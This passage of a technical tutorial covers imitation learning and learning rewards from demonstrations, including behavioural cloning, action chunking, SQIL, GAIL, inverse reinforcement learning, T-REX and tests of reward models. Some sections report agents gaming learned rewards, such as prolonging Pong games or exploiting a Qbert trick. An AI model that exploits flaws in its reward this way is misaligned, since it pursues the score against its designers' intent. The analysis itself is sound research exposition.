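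These are worst cases, so they don't imply that every robot will fail. The walking body in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, yet longer tasks didn't worsen its performance. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough band of states around the usual path.

### Adding noise during collection

Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose is one way to widen that band. The software adds a small random change to each command before carrying it out, and the demonstrator reacts to the result. If the change turns the car slightly right, the driver steers back left, and the recording contains a recovery. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose without disturbing the driver.

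Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out when this is enough. In their version, the system carries out the noisy command but records the clean one:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\; a_t + \sigma z_t), \qquad \text{recorded pair: } (s_t, a_t)$$

where f describes how the system moves, z is random and σ sets the size of the push. If the recordings contained the noisy commands, the network would learn the pushes as well. In tests on the Half Cheetah with large pushes, that mistake was catastrophic.

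The dataset should also include some undisturbed demonstrations, because the disturbances shift the average path slightly and a policy trained only on disturbed runs can learn that shift. With an equal mix of the two, the error over a whole run grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, if the system is smooth and the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. The system magnifies disturbances in the same directions in which it magnifies mistakes, so the disturbances help most where they are most needed.

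On the Half Cheetah, a single round of noisy collection did about as well as DAgger, and nobody had to label the learner's states. But the demonstrators in these tests were trained programs that respond to every push immediately. A person would react more slowly and might find it hard to thread a needle with a robot that keeps twitching. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots.

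### Executing several actions at a time

In *action chunking*, the network predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of them before the next observation. Many current robot policies work this way, and the longest sequences last between half a second and a second. The drawback is that the robot can't react to changes between observations.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues give one explanation for why chunking helps. Suppose a system shrinks any deviation to 80% of its size at each step, but each time the policy observes the state, its imperfect reaction makes the deviation 1.5 times larger. If it observes at every step, the deviation is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 per step and grows about 38-fold in 20 steps. If it observes at every fourth step, the deviation is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8⁴ = 0.61 every four steps, and less than a tenth of it is left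 after 20 steps. They proved that in a stable system, long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, keep the error of a whole run within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task is.

A robot arm usually has the stability that chunking needs because the policy only sets where the gripper should go, and a fast built-in controller keeps it on course. On a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the network to predict further ahead made little lasting difference. The Half Cheetah has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse.

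Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that a different explanation matters more for most robot policies. People act on what they remember, but a typical policy receives only the last one or two camera frames. When a person pauses before inserting a part, two frames don't show how long the pause has lasted. A policy that uses new frames at every step may pause forever, whereas one that executes a long chunk of actions continues through the pause to the insertion.

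To test this, they trained diffusion policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot executed before observing again. In a simulated task of screwing a leg onto a table, one scripted demonstrator acted only on information that those two frames would contain. Another had hidden habits that imitated human ones, such as waiting for up to 16 steps or repeating an alignment movement up to three times. With the first demonstrator, the policy did best when the robot observed after every action. With the second, as with human demonstrators, it did best when the robot executed an intermediate number of actions between observations. Observing after every action also worked best in three other simulated tasks when scripted demonstrators that didn't rely on memory replaced the human ones.

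They then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless demonstrator did best when it executed actions in chunks of four, which fits the explanation by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 barely changed the best chunk length. Three rounds of human-gated corrections, with 40 per round, fixed missed insertions but not the endless repetition, because the corrections came from a demonstrator with the same hidden habits.

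The two teams disagree about the tool-hanging task, where chunks helped even though the demonstrator was a deterministic program without memory and the policy had full information about the scene. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training set had only 100 demonstrations, and the program succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successes may have changed the behaviour the policy had to copy. Most likely, both explanations are correct, and compounding error matters most when data are scarce. But the direct tests of compounding error covered only the table-leg task.

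If missing memory is the problem, showing the policy more frames should remove the need for long chunks. It did so in all four simulated tasks. On two real tasks with a two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, the success rates over 20 trials were:

| Frames seen | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions per look | Paper, 2 actions per look | Paper, 8 actions per look |
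|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With eight frames, the robot could stop tipping as soon as one pill came out. The best long-memory policy beat the best short-memory policy by only three trials out of 20 on the pill task and one on the paper task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The reversal is more convincing because it appears in both tasks and in the simulations. Twelve frames did worse than eight, probably because a larger input needs more data.

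Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They matched chunking's performance with policies that didn't explicitly use chunking, and in many settings exceeded that performance with "delayed" policies, which choose each action from an older observation. The later actions in a chunk are also based on an old observation, so some of chunking's benefit may come from that delay.

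The number of actions a trained policy executes per observation is one of the easiest things to tune, since changing it requires no retraining. Zeng and colleagues report that the best choice can raise the success rate by tens of percentage points.

### Copying irrelevant cues

Most policies see so few frames because a longer history can also teach a policy to repeat the previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, which is 300 steps, and sets off at the last one. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 299 of those 300 steps correctly, but on the road it never sets off.

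De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified this as a general problem of cloning, in which the network learns to rely on something that correlates with the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the repeated-action case the copycat problem. A policy can fail in a related way without seeing any history. If it receives the car's speed as an input, it can learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

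*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists newer examples in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Some policies choose actions based on the camera's position and ignore the instruction, and many hardly react when the wording changes. If every recording made from the left-hand camera shows the robot picking up a cup, the camera angle predicts the action as well as the word "cup" does.

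*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical sign in tests, which is a low prediction error on recorded data together with poor performance when the policy runs. Compounding error produces the same pattern, so a team can tell the two problems apart by changing only the suspected cue. For the car, the team shows the policy a green light twice, once with "brake" as the previous action and once with "accelerate". If the output follows the previous action, the policy is copying it. For the robot, the team keeps the scene the same and asks for the plate instead of the cup.

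Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of them for one form of the problem:

- De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can use different combinations of inputs, then run it in the environment to find the combination that works. They validated this only in simplified settings, where they had added the misleading cue themselves.
- The copycat paper targets the previous action specifically. Knowing the misleading cue in advance makes its method simpler, and the learner doesn't need to interact with the environment during training.
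- Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state of the system to find out which inputs the demonstrator doesn't respond to, and hide those from the network. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that matters, and tested it on two simple simulated control tasks.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that none of the specialised fixes has been shown to work on another form of the problem, and describes DAgger as the general but resource-intensive alternative. With DAgger, when the cloned policy keeps the car stopped at a green light, a person labels those states "go". The dataset then contains many examples in which the previous action was to brake and the right action is to accelerate, so repeating the previous action no longer gives a low loss.

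## Giving demonstrations the highest reward

A cloned policy has no guidance in states the demonstrator never reached. DAgger provides it by asking the person for more labels. Engineers can instead give the demonstrations a high reward and other behaviour a lower one, and the agent learns to reach the high reward by practising with reinforcement learning. The person may not be needed after recording the demonstrations, but the agent needs a simulator or a real robot to practise on.

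### Why demonstrations alone cannot train a scorer

A reward model trained only on top-scored demonstrations can fit them perfectly by giving every situation the top score, including one where the car is in a ditch. Adding more demonstrations doesn't help, because that same score fits them too.

The training data therefore also need examples of other behaviour with lower labels. The model will learn whatever separates these examples from the demonstrations, so the choice of examples matters. If they show random steering, the model may learn only to penalise swerving, and it could give a high score to a car that drives smoothly into oncoming traffic. If they are slightly altered copies of the demonstrations, the model has to learn finer distinctions, but it may also penalise harmless changes. Recordings of the agent's own driving show the mistakes it currently makes, but they become outdated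 as the agent improves.

### A top score for each segment

The simplest way to label a demonstration is to give it the highest score, which Metz and colleagues proposed in *RLHF-Blender* but did not test. The squared-error loss then trains the model to make its rewards for the steps of a segment add up to that score.

Suppose the top score is 10 and the segment has 50 steps. The label doesn't show which steps mattered. The model can assign 0.2 to every step, or 10 to the step when a gripper closes on a cup and 0 to the other 49, and the loss is zero either way. If the predictions add up to only 6, the derivative of (10 − 6)² with respect to each step's reward is −8, so training pushes all 50 rewards up equally.

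Overlapping segments don't solve this if they all get the top score. Steps 1 to 50 and steps 2 to 51 have 49 steps in common. If both segments score 10, subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$\hat r_{51} = \hat r_1$$

even if step 1 is an idle pause and step 51 is the grasp. If the second segment scored 7 instead, step 51 would have to be worth 3 less than step 1, which is real information about individual steps. Segments with a range of scores can therefore show where the reward belongs.

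A demonstration's length also affects its average reward per step. If it ends after 25 steps and still gets a 10, the average is 0.4, twice that of the longer segment. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues used summed scores from 1 to 10 for ratings but trained on pairs for demonstrations.

### A fixed reward of 1 or 0

Another option is to give each recorded step a fixed reward instead of learning a reward model. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the agent takes itself. The name stands for soft Q imitation learning, after the reinforcement learning algorithm it modifies.

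That algorithm trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. The agent picks actions with probability proportional to e raised to the power Q(s, a), so it usually prefers high values but still tries other actions. SQIL works as follows:

1. Store the demonstrated steps in a memory, each with a reward of 1. A step consists of a state, an action and the next state.
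2. Let the agent act, and store its steps with a reward of 0, even where it did exactly what the demonstrator did.
3. Draw a training batch, half from the demonstrations and half from the agent's experience.
4. Move each Q(s, a) in the batch towards its reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the training error settles.

The value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the actions available there, and the loss adds up the errors from the two halves of the batch:

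$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

$$L = \underset{\text{demonstrations}}{\text{mean}}\big(Q(s,a) - 1 - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 + \lambda\,\underset{\text{own steps}}{\text{mean}}\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

Here s′ is the next state and λ sets the weight of the agent's own steps. A λ of 1 worked well in many of the tasks.

A simplified calculation, using an ordinary maximum instead of the smoothed one, shows how this brings a stray car back to its lane. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving in the lane forever at a reward of 1 per step is worth 10. If the car is on the grass, an action that returns it to the lane gets a reward of 0 now and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An action that leaves the car one more step from the lane is worth 8.1, and staying on the grass forever is worth 0. The agent therefore learns to return to the lane. It can do so without a demonstration of a recovery because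 its own experience shows where each action leads.

The reward for copying the demonstrator shrinks as the agent improves, because more and more of its good steps enter the memory with a reward of 0. Equal sampling limits the damage. If the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, any given step is equally common in both halves of the batch, so its average reward is 0.5 when λ is 1. In general, the effective reward stays at or above

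$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If the memory held 10,000 demonstrated steps and 990,000 of the agent's own, drawing batches at random from all of them would lower the average reward to 0.01. Reddy and colleagues report that the remaining decay did no harm in practice if they stopped training once the error had levelled off.

#### The link to behavioural cloning

SQIL turns out to be close to behavioural cloning with an added penalty. Any Q function implies a reward for each step,

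$$R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

and SQIL pulls this reward towards 1 on demonstrated steps and towards 0 on the agent's own. On demonstrated steps, the error is

$$(R_Q - 1)^2 = R_Q^2 - 2R_Q + 1$$

The first term penalises large implied rewards, just as the loss does on the agent's own steps. The second term raises the implied rewards along the demonstration. With γ = 1, these add up over a demonstration of T steps to

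$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_Q(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] + V(s_0) - V(s_T)$$

The policy's probability for an action is e^(Q − V), so the sum on the right is the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, which cloning maximises. The last term is zero if nothing happens after the demonstration ends.

SQIL therefore clones the demonstrator, keeps the implied rewards small wherever the agent goes, and favours a high value for the starting state. Cloning alone can leave Q with arbitrary values away from the demonstrations. The penalty on implied rewards prevents this by tying each state's value to the values of the states that follow it.

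#### Tests from unfamiliar starting points

In a car racing game with image input, Reddy and colleagues recorded demonstrations that began with the car parallel to the track. They trained the agents with the car turned by 90 degrees, so that it had to make a tight turn before it could follow the demonstrator. The average score was 375 for SQIL, −45 for behavioural cloning and 480 for the expert. The cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass. From the original start, where copying the demonstrator was enough, SQIL and cloning did about equally well, scoring 704 and 698.

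SQIL practised from the new starting position, whereas cloning used only the recordings. The gap therefore measures the benefit of practice together with that of the fixed reward. The Lunar Lander game, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft, allowed a closer look. The researchers again moved the start to a place that no demonstration had visited, and they also removed parts of SQIL one at a time. The success rates were:

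| Method | New start | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 93% | 89% |
| SQIL | 89% | 88% |
| Cloning with the penalty, without the starting-state term | 66% | 89% |
| SQIL with experience from random actions | 47% | 82% |
| SQIL with γ = 0, which ignores the next state | 41% | 84% |
| SQIL without experience of its own | 12% | 87% |
| Behavioural cloning | 7% | 93% |

The changes made little difference when the agent began from the original start. From the new start, SQIL needed its own experience, and random experience was a poor substitute. The third row is surprising because that method differs from SQIL only in how it treats the value of the starting state. The link to cloning explains why SQIL can recover from mistakes, but not why it does so much better than the method in the third row.

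SQIL doesn't learn a separate reward model. The 1s and 0s are labels in a memory, and training produces a Q function and the policy derived from it. A team that wants to score new clips, or to train a different agent with the same reward, needs another method. Reddy and colleagues left the problem of recovering the demonstrator's reward to future work. They also had not proved that SQIL would match the demonstrator's behaviour, even with unlimited demonstrations.

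### Pairs in which the demonstration wins

Engineers can train a reusable reward model by pairing each demonstration with a contrasting behaviour, labelling the demonstration as preferred, and training on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Software can generate any number of pairs, as researchers have done for Atari games.

Metz and colleagues made demonstrations for such pairs by resetting the simulator to states that partly trained agents had reached and letting several expert programs continue from there. They kept the best continuation if it earned more reward than the agent's own.

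Random behaviour worked better as the contrast than other suboptimal rollouts. The researchers don't explain why, but one possible reason is that a half-trained agent sometimes performs nearly as well as the expert, which random behaviour seldom does. When that happens, the expert is still labelled the clear winner, so the model has to find a large difference where there is almost none.

A label can also be wrong when the two segments start from different states. An expert that takes over a robot in a bad position may only partly recover. Its segment could then earn less reward than random movement from a good position, but the expert's segment would still be labeled the winner. Starting both segments from the same state would remove this source of error.

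Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, made the contrast from the demonstration itself. A person guides a robot arm along a path ξ, and software bends the path into nearby alternatives:

$$\hat\xi = \xi + Mz$$

Here z is random noise, and the matrix M spreads it along the path so that the result is smooth. Without this smoothing, the model could pick out the demonstration by penalising jerky movement instead of learning where the arm should go. However, this method labels every deviation as a mistake, so if the person took an unnecessary detour, the model learns to prefer the detour to nearby paths without it.

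The demonstration is also always preferred in these pairs. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two summed rewards grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so training can inflate the rewards without limit. Mehta and Losey kept the reward for each state between −1 and 1, which caps the gap.

They tested the method with simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings gave significantly better paths than six demonstrations. The researchers computed a path with a high learned reward using an optimiser rather than reinforcement learning, which can be slow or unsafe next to a person. Using an optimiser is practical for a robot arm, whose movements are easy to predict, but would be much harder for a walking robot.

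### A classifier retrained as the agent improves

A fixed set of contrast behaviour becomes less useful during training. If the model has learned to tell demonstrations from random movement, an agent can earn a high reward by no longer moving at random, even if it still does the task badly. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, solved this by updating the contrast throughout training. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

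1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Train a classifier D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a step came from the agent and not from the demonstrator.
3. Change the policy slightly so that the classifier gives its steps a lower probability of coming from the agent.

Ho and Ermon use ln D as a cost, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the agent, so the reward is −ln D. The reward is 0.11 when D is 90% and 2.30 when D is 10%. When the agent learns to avoid one telltale mistake, the next round of training fits the classifier to whatever differences remain.

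The best possible classifier compares how often the agent and the demonstrator produce each combination of state and action. If these frequencies are ρ_π and ρ_E,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}$$

For example, if sharp left turns at a certain corner make up 3% of the agent's steps and 1% of the demonstrator's, D is 0.75. When the frequencies match everywhere, as they do for a perfectly trained agent, D is 0.5 and every step gets the same reward of 0.69. The final classifier may therefore be a poor reward for training another agent, so GAIL's useful product is the policy.

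Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 steps each from trained programs. On the Humanoid, GAIL reached expert performance with every amount of data they tried, whereas behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of that level. On Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning with the true reward, and they suggested that starting from a cloned policy would speed it up.

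The classifier can be difficult to train on images. In the car racing tests by Reddy and colleagues, GAIL scored −97 from the turned start. From the original start, it scored −66, while plain cloning scored 698.

The sign of the reward can also unintentionally help or hurt the agent. Because −ln D is always positive and the agent earns nothing after an episode ends, it has a reason to keep the episode going. That helps in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the player has to stay alive, but it would hurt in a task where the goal is to finish quickly. After correcting for this, Reddy and colleagues found that SQIL outperformed GAIL on both games. Without the correction, GAIL did better than SQIL on Breakout and about as well on Space Invaders.

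### A demonstration as a noisy choice

The constructions so far use labels that engineers chose by hand. A more principled approach starts with a model of how people produce demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. The options are the two clips on the screen when a person makes a comparison, and all the trajectories the person could have shown when they give a demonstration.

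To turn this into a formula, suppose researchers know only that people's average reward falls a certain amount, ε, short of the best possible reward. Many probability distributions over trajectories fit that description. The one that assumes the least beyond it has the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Finding it means maximising

$$-\sum_\xi p(\xi)\ln p(\xi) + \beta\Big(\sum_\xi p(\xi)r(\xi) - r_{max} + \varepsilon\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_\xi p(\xi) - 1\Big)$$

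where β enforces the average reward and μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each trajectory to zero gives −ln p(ξ) − 1 + βr(ξ) + μ = 0. The probability of a trajectory is therefore proportional to e raised to the power βr(ξ), and the probability of a demonstration ξ_d is

$$P(\xi_d \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_d)}}{\sum_{\xi} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$$

Suppose a driver has three routes, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0. If β is 1, the driver takes them with probabilities 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If β is 0, the driver picks at random, and if β is 5, the driver takes the best route more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches the strict definition of a demonstration, under which no other trajectory is better. With only two options, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry, so pairing a demonstration with contrast behaviour means assuming that the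 person chose between those two.

In this model, a constant reward no longer fits perfectly. It gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so the loss is −ln(1/3), or 1.10, when a driver takes the best route. The true rewards give a loss of 0.35 for the same choice. The losses differ because the denominator also includes every route the driver did not take.

Training raises the reward of the demonstrated trajectory and lowers the reward of each trajectory in proportion to its current probability. In the example, it lowers the reward of the second-best route much more than that of the worst one. The most useful behaviour to compare with the demonstration is therefore whatever the current reward model already scores highly. An agent trained on that reward will produce such behaviour, which is why the reward model is retrained as the agent improves.

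#### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the maximum-entropy principle to infer rewards from demonstrations. The main practical difficulty is computing the denominator, which is a sum over all possible action sequences. With three steering choices at each of 100 steps, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, so for large tasks researchers have to approximate the sum, for instance by sampling.

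The formula also assumes that the person picks a whole trajectory in advance. As Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out, nobody can do that when chance affects what happens next. A driver can choose how to steer but not whether the car in front brakes. The usual remedy is to apply the formula to one action at a time, with the expected future value Q in place of the trajectory's reward:

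$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

This version is called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. SQIL uses the same formula for its policy, with β = 1, and GAIL's derivation starts from the corresponding objective. Written with rewards instead of costs, the task is to find the reward r that maximises

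$$\mathbb{E}_{demonstrator}[r] - \max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi)\Big)$$

where H(π) is the entropy of policy π. The demonstrator has to do well against the best rival policy, which gets a bonus for variety. If the reward is constant, the rival earns as much as the demonstrator and collects the largest possible bonus by acting at random, so a constant reward is a poor solution.

Ho and Ermon proved that if the learned reward is unrestricted, an agent trained on it will visit every combination of state and action exactly as often as the demonstrator. Matching a limited number of recordings this exactly would be a mistake, because the agent would have to avoid every combination that wasn't recorded. GAIL's classifier relaxes this requirement because it is a network that generalises between similar states.

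### How reliable the demonstrator is

The coefficient β expresses how reliably the person picks high-reward behaviour. Researchers often set it to 1 or another fixed value, although demonstrating with an awkward joystick is much harder than comparing two clips. Ghosal and colleagues instead measured β by giving people a known reward and recording how well they pursued it.

Suppose a person is told the rewards of the three routes and makes 20 drives, taking the best route 14 times, the second-best 5 times and the worst once. The average reward is 2.6. The best-fitting β, about 0.9, is the one for which the formula predicts the same average.

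The reward has to be known, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, β may matter little if a network can scale its rewards freely and learns from only one kind of feedback. It matters when the rewards have a fixed range, or when one reward has to fit both careful comparisons and clumsy demonstrations.

Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If a person picks a route worth 2 less than the best one, then under the true reward that choice has a probability of at most e^(−2β). This bound is 14% if β is 1 and two in a billion if β is 10, so when the estimate is too high, a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. Underestimating β makes the learner slower to draw conclusions. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimates did much more harm, and they recommend erring on the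 low side.

They also tested simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when the people were short-sighted or paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. β can describe how often people miss their goal, but it can't correct for misses that always go in the same direction. The drivers who wanted a car to drive more defensively than they did are an example of this consistent difference.

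In a small study with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, rewards learned from demonstrations were better with the fitted β than with the default of 1. For comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, fitting β made little difference. In simulation, an unreliable person conveyed more through comparisons than through demonstrations. A demonstrator who acts nearly at random can produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, whereas a well-chosen comparison leaves only two relevant options. The method requires people to set aside their own goals and pursue a reward someone else gives them, which limits its practical use.

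### The wrong set of alternatives

The formula also depends on the options in the denominator, which the researcher knows for a comparison but has to assume for a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse.

Suppose a person controls a robot arm with a joystick that allows only slow movement, and every demonstration takes a minute. If the learner assumes the person could have done the task in ten seconds, it treats the faster versions as rejected and may infer that slow movement is better. If it assumes the person could choose only among movements the joystick allows, the demonstrations are no evidence against moving faster.

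Leaving out options that the person did have is also a problem. If a driver avoids a short route past a school and the learner's options don't include it, the demonstration provides no reason to give that route a low reward. An agent might later discover the route and take it because it is short.

Using contrast behaviour involves the same assumption. Ranking a demonstration above a rollout implies that the person could have produced the rollout but chose something better. That ranking may be wrong if a trained agent moves faster and more precisely than any person can.

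### Ranking the demonstrations

Top-score labels also ignore differences between demonstrations. If three people drive a lap in 60, 50 and 45 seconds, each lap gets a 10, and the labels don't train the model to prefer the fastest. Ranking the laps only claims that some are better than others, which is a weaker claim than saying all three are the best possible.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method based on this idea. T-REX trains a reward model on pairs of demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trains an agent on the learned reward. A reward of zero everywhere can't fit the data, because it predicts a tie for every pair. The loss contrasts the demonstrations with each other, and the reward model needs only observations, not the demonstrators' actions.

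If the reward model learns from the three laps that faster is better, it can score a 40-second lap above all of them. The agent can then surpass the demonstrators, which is difficult if their laps already get the highest reward. But if the faster drivers also cut more corners, the model might learn to reward cutting even more of them.

Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore took short clips from each pair of demonstrations and assumed that the clip from the better demonstration was also better. This assumption is sometimes false, but it gave them 6,000 training pairs for most of the Atari games. They also chose the better demonstration's clip to start no earlier in the game than the other clip, so that the reward would tend to rise with progress.

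For eight Atari games, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and the researchers ranked them by the true game score. They hid the score on the screen from the reward model. The table compares the best demonstration with the average score of the best of three trained agents:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
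| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX also beat the best recording by human novices in three of five games, again with rankings based on the true score. When crowdworkers ranked the agents' demonstrations instead, they agreed with the true order for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrators in five of the eight games. On the simulated Hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

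Ranking works only if the demonstrations differ in quality, so a team that has kept only its best recordings has little to rank.

The learned rewards were less reliable than most of the scores suggest. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games, and the agent learned to prolong them without clearly winning or losing. In Qbert, the learned rewards tracked the true score poorly, yet the agent far outscored every demonstration because it had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown.

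## Testing a reward model learned from demonstrations

A flaw in a reward model can become a flaw in the agent that practises on it, so a team should test the model before relying on it. The usual tests, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

| Test | What the team measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out labels | How often the model predicts labels it did not train on | Flaws that the training and test labels share |
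| Known reward | How closely the learned reward follows the true one | Whether an agent can learn the task from it |
| Bad or unfamiliar behaviour | Scores for failures and new situations | Failures that nobody thought to include |
| Agent training | Task success of an agent trained on the model | Harm that the success criterion ignores |

### Accuracy on held-out labels

The team tests the model on pairs from demonstrations it never trained on, counting how often it gives the preferred segment the higher total reward. Poor accuracy is a good reason to stop, but high accuracy is weaker evidence because the held-out pairs are usually as easy as the training pairs. If the worse segment in every pair comes from random steering, a model can rank 99% of pairs correctly and still not distinguish a careful driver from a careless one.

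An overall figure can also hide the comparison that matters most. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores videos of robots, on a task in which a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in about 17% of the failures the robot had opened the wrong drawer, and successes outscored those only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two kinds of failure:

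$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

In most of the other failures the robot achieved little, which made them easy to recognise.

### Shortcuts from easy contrasts

Suppose people record the demonstrations by daylight, and the contrast behaviour comes from the robot running alone at night. A reward model can label every pair correctly by checking how bright the picture is. It will be just as accurate on held-out pairs, because they come from the same sessions. An agent that practises at night will then get a low reward whatever it does.

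A reward model trained to distinguish demonstrations from other behaviour may learn to recognise the setting in which the demonstrations were recorded. Two symptoms are near-perfect accuracy after very little training and a gap between the scores for the two kinds of behaviour in the first frame, before the robot has moved. To confirm the problem, an operator can fail on purpose in the demonstration setting. If the failure scores as highly as a demonstration, the model is probably recognising the setting. The remedy is to record both kinds of behaviour with the same equipment, lighting and background.

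Software-generated examples of failure can also create shortcuts. ReWiND, a robot reward model, trains on successful videos played backwards and labelled with low scores. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a real setback, such as dropping an object, happens forwards in time. They warn that a model trained on altered recordings can learn to detect the alteration instead of the failure. Recordings of real failures avoid this problem but take longer to collect.

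### Agreement with the true reward for six kinds of feedback

Simulated tasks usually come with a reward, so researchers can hide it during training and compare it with the learned one afterwards. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues did this for six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Software produced all the labels:

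| Feedback | Simulated label |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's true return |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher true return wins |
| Demonstration | An expert program's segment wins against random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's segment wins against the agent's, from the same starting state |
| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions |
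| Descriptive preference | The cluster with the higher average reward wins |

The agents' segments came from 20 saved stages of training, so they ranged from clumsy to skilled. Each kind of feedback had five datasets of 10,000 segments or clusters. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then trained new agents on the learned rewards.

For the simulated bodies, most of the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true one. The exceptions were those learned from demonstrations and corrections. Metz and colleagues explain that these labels depend on what the expert does, not directly on the true reward. For demonstrations, contrasting them with random behaviour may also contribute, because it gives the model no examples of how to rank behaviour between the two.

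Correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well an agent would do. On the Humanoid, agents trained on the reward learned from demonstrations performed almost as well as the experts, despite the low correlation. On the four-legged Ant, correlations were high but agents fell well short of the experts.

Demonstrations produced the best agents of any feedback type in Swimmer, where a jointed body has to swim forward, although learned rewards did significantly worse there than the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences were generally the strongest feedback types, but they would be harder to collect from people.

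Metz and colleagues also added noise to the labels. More noise generally lowered the correlation with the true reward. The drop was largest for ratings and comparisons, while the correlation for demonstrations, which was already low, changed less. The agents were often surprisingly robust to the noise, though less so in Swimmer than in Hopper or Half Cheetah. Moderate noise sometimes even improved them, perhaps because it made the model less likely to learn fine distinctions between similar segments.

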